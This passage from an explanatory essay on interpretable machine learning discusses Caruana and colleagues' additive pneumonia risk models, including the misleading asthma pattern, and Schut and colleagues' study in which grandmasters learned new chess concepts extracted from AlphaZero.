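where *β*₀ is a baseline, each *fⱼ* is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heatmap for a pair of features. A patient with an average risk of about 10% starts at −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the risk to about 23%. The curves and heatmaps are the model itself, so they are faithful by construction.

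The model ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (0.858 against 0.843), and it learned the asthma pattern too. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains these patterns as well, and they recommend investigating before removing the terms or redrawing their curves.

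Odd patterns need investigation because people can usually think of a reason for them. The model's estimate of risk jumps at about age 67, and the researchers suggest that retirement may have changed patients' activity or health insurance. They find the jump at 86 harder to explain and note that it might be an artefact of the model. Neither jump is necessarily real. An expert who kept only the patterns they could explain could easily keep an error and remove a real effect.

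The pneumonia model had only 56 terms, so an expert could look at all of them. A second model, which predicted which patients would soon return to hospital, had more than 4,000. For individual patients, Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that raised the risk most. Such a display would be poor at exposing an error like the asthma rule, because that rule lowered the estimated risk and would be near the bottom of the list.

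The people who reviewed the pneumonia models were also looking for faults before anyone used the models. In the experiment with a deliberately biased AI, clinicians had to notice the fault while diagnosing a patient, and the heatmaps did little to protect them from it.

### Chess ideas that experts found unnatural

An unfamiliar explanation can also contain something worth learning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person.

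The researchers represented each idea as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a weight to each unit in one layer of AlphaZero's network. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero rated best in a position with sequences it rated lower. They then looked for a vector *v* that used as few units as possible and made *v* · *z*⁺ higher than *v* · *z*⁻ at each step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity during the best-rated sequence and *z*⁻ is its activity during a lower-rated one. Other positions that met the same conditions served as examples of the idea.

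They then filtered the ideas for whether they were teachable and new. They tested whether an idea was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and testing it on others. An idea counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the vector better than patterns from human games could. The first filter removed 97.6% of the ideas and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 18 in every 1,000.

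Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for the same puzzles and tried new puzzles. They received no names or descriptions of the ideas, so the examples were their only explanation.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
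| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to later trade its queen for two less valuable pieces. Players learn to avoid such trades. In another puzzle for the same idea, the grandmaster called a plan "not natural". A developer who selected examples for their fit with established chess principles would probably have rejected these puzzles.

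Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers ruled out a similar possibility for the AI student by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it less than examples of the idea, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A puzzle counted as solved only if the answer matched AlphaZero's move, and the test came after a short period of study, so it can't show whether the grandmasters later won more games.

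Chess players can check an unfamiliar plan by playing it out, losing nothing if it fails. The hospitals' records could not be used to check the asthma rule this way, because they showed how patients with asthma fared in intensive care, not how they would have fared at home. The clinicians treating sepsis also had no safe way to try unusual advice, so rejecting it may have been reasonable even if the model was right.
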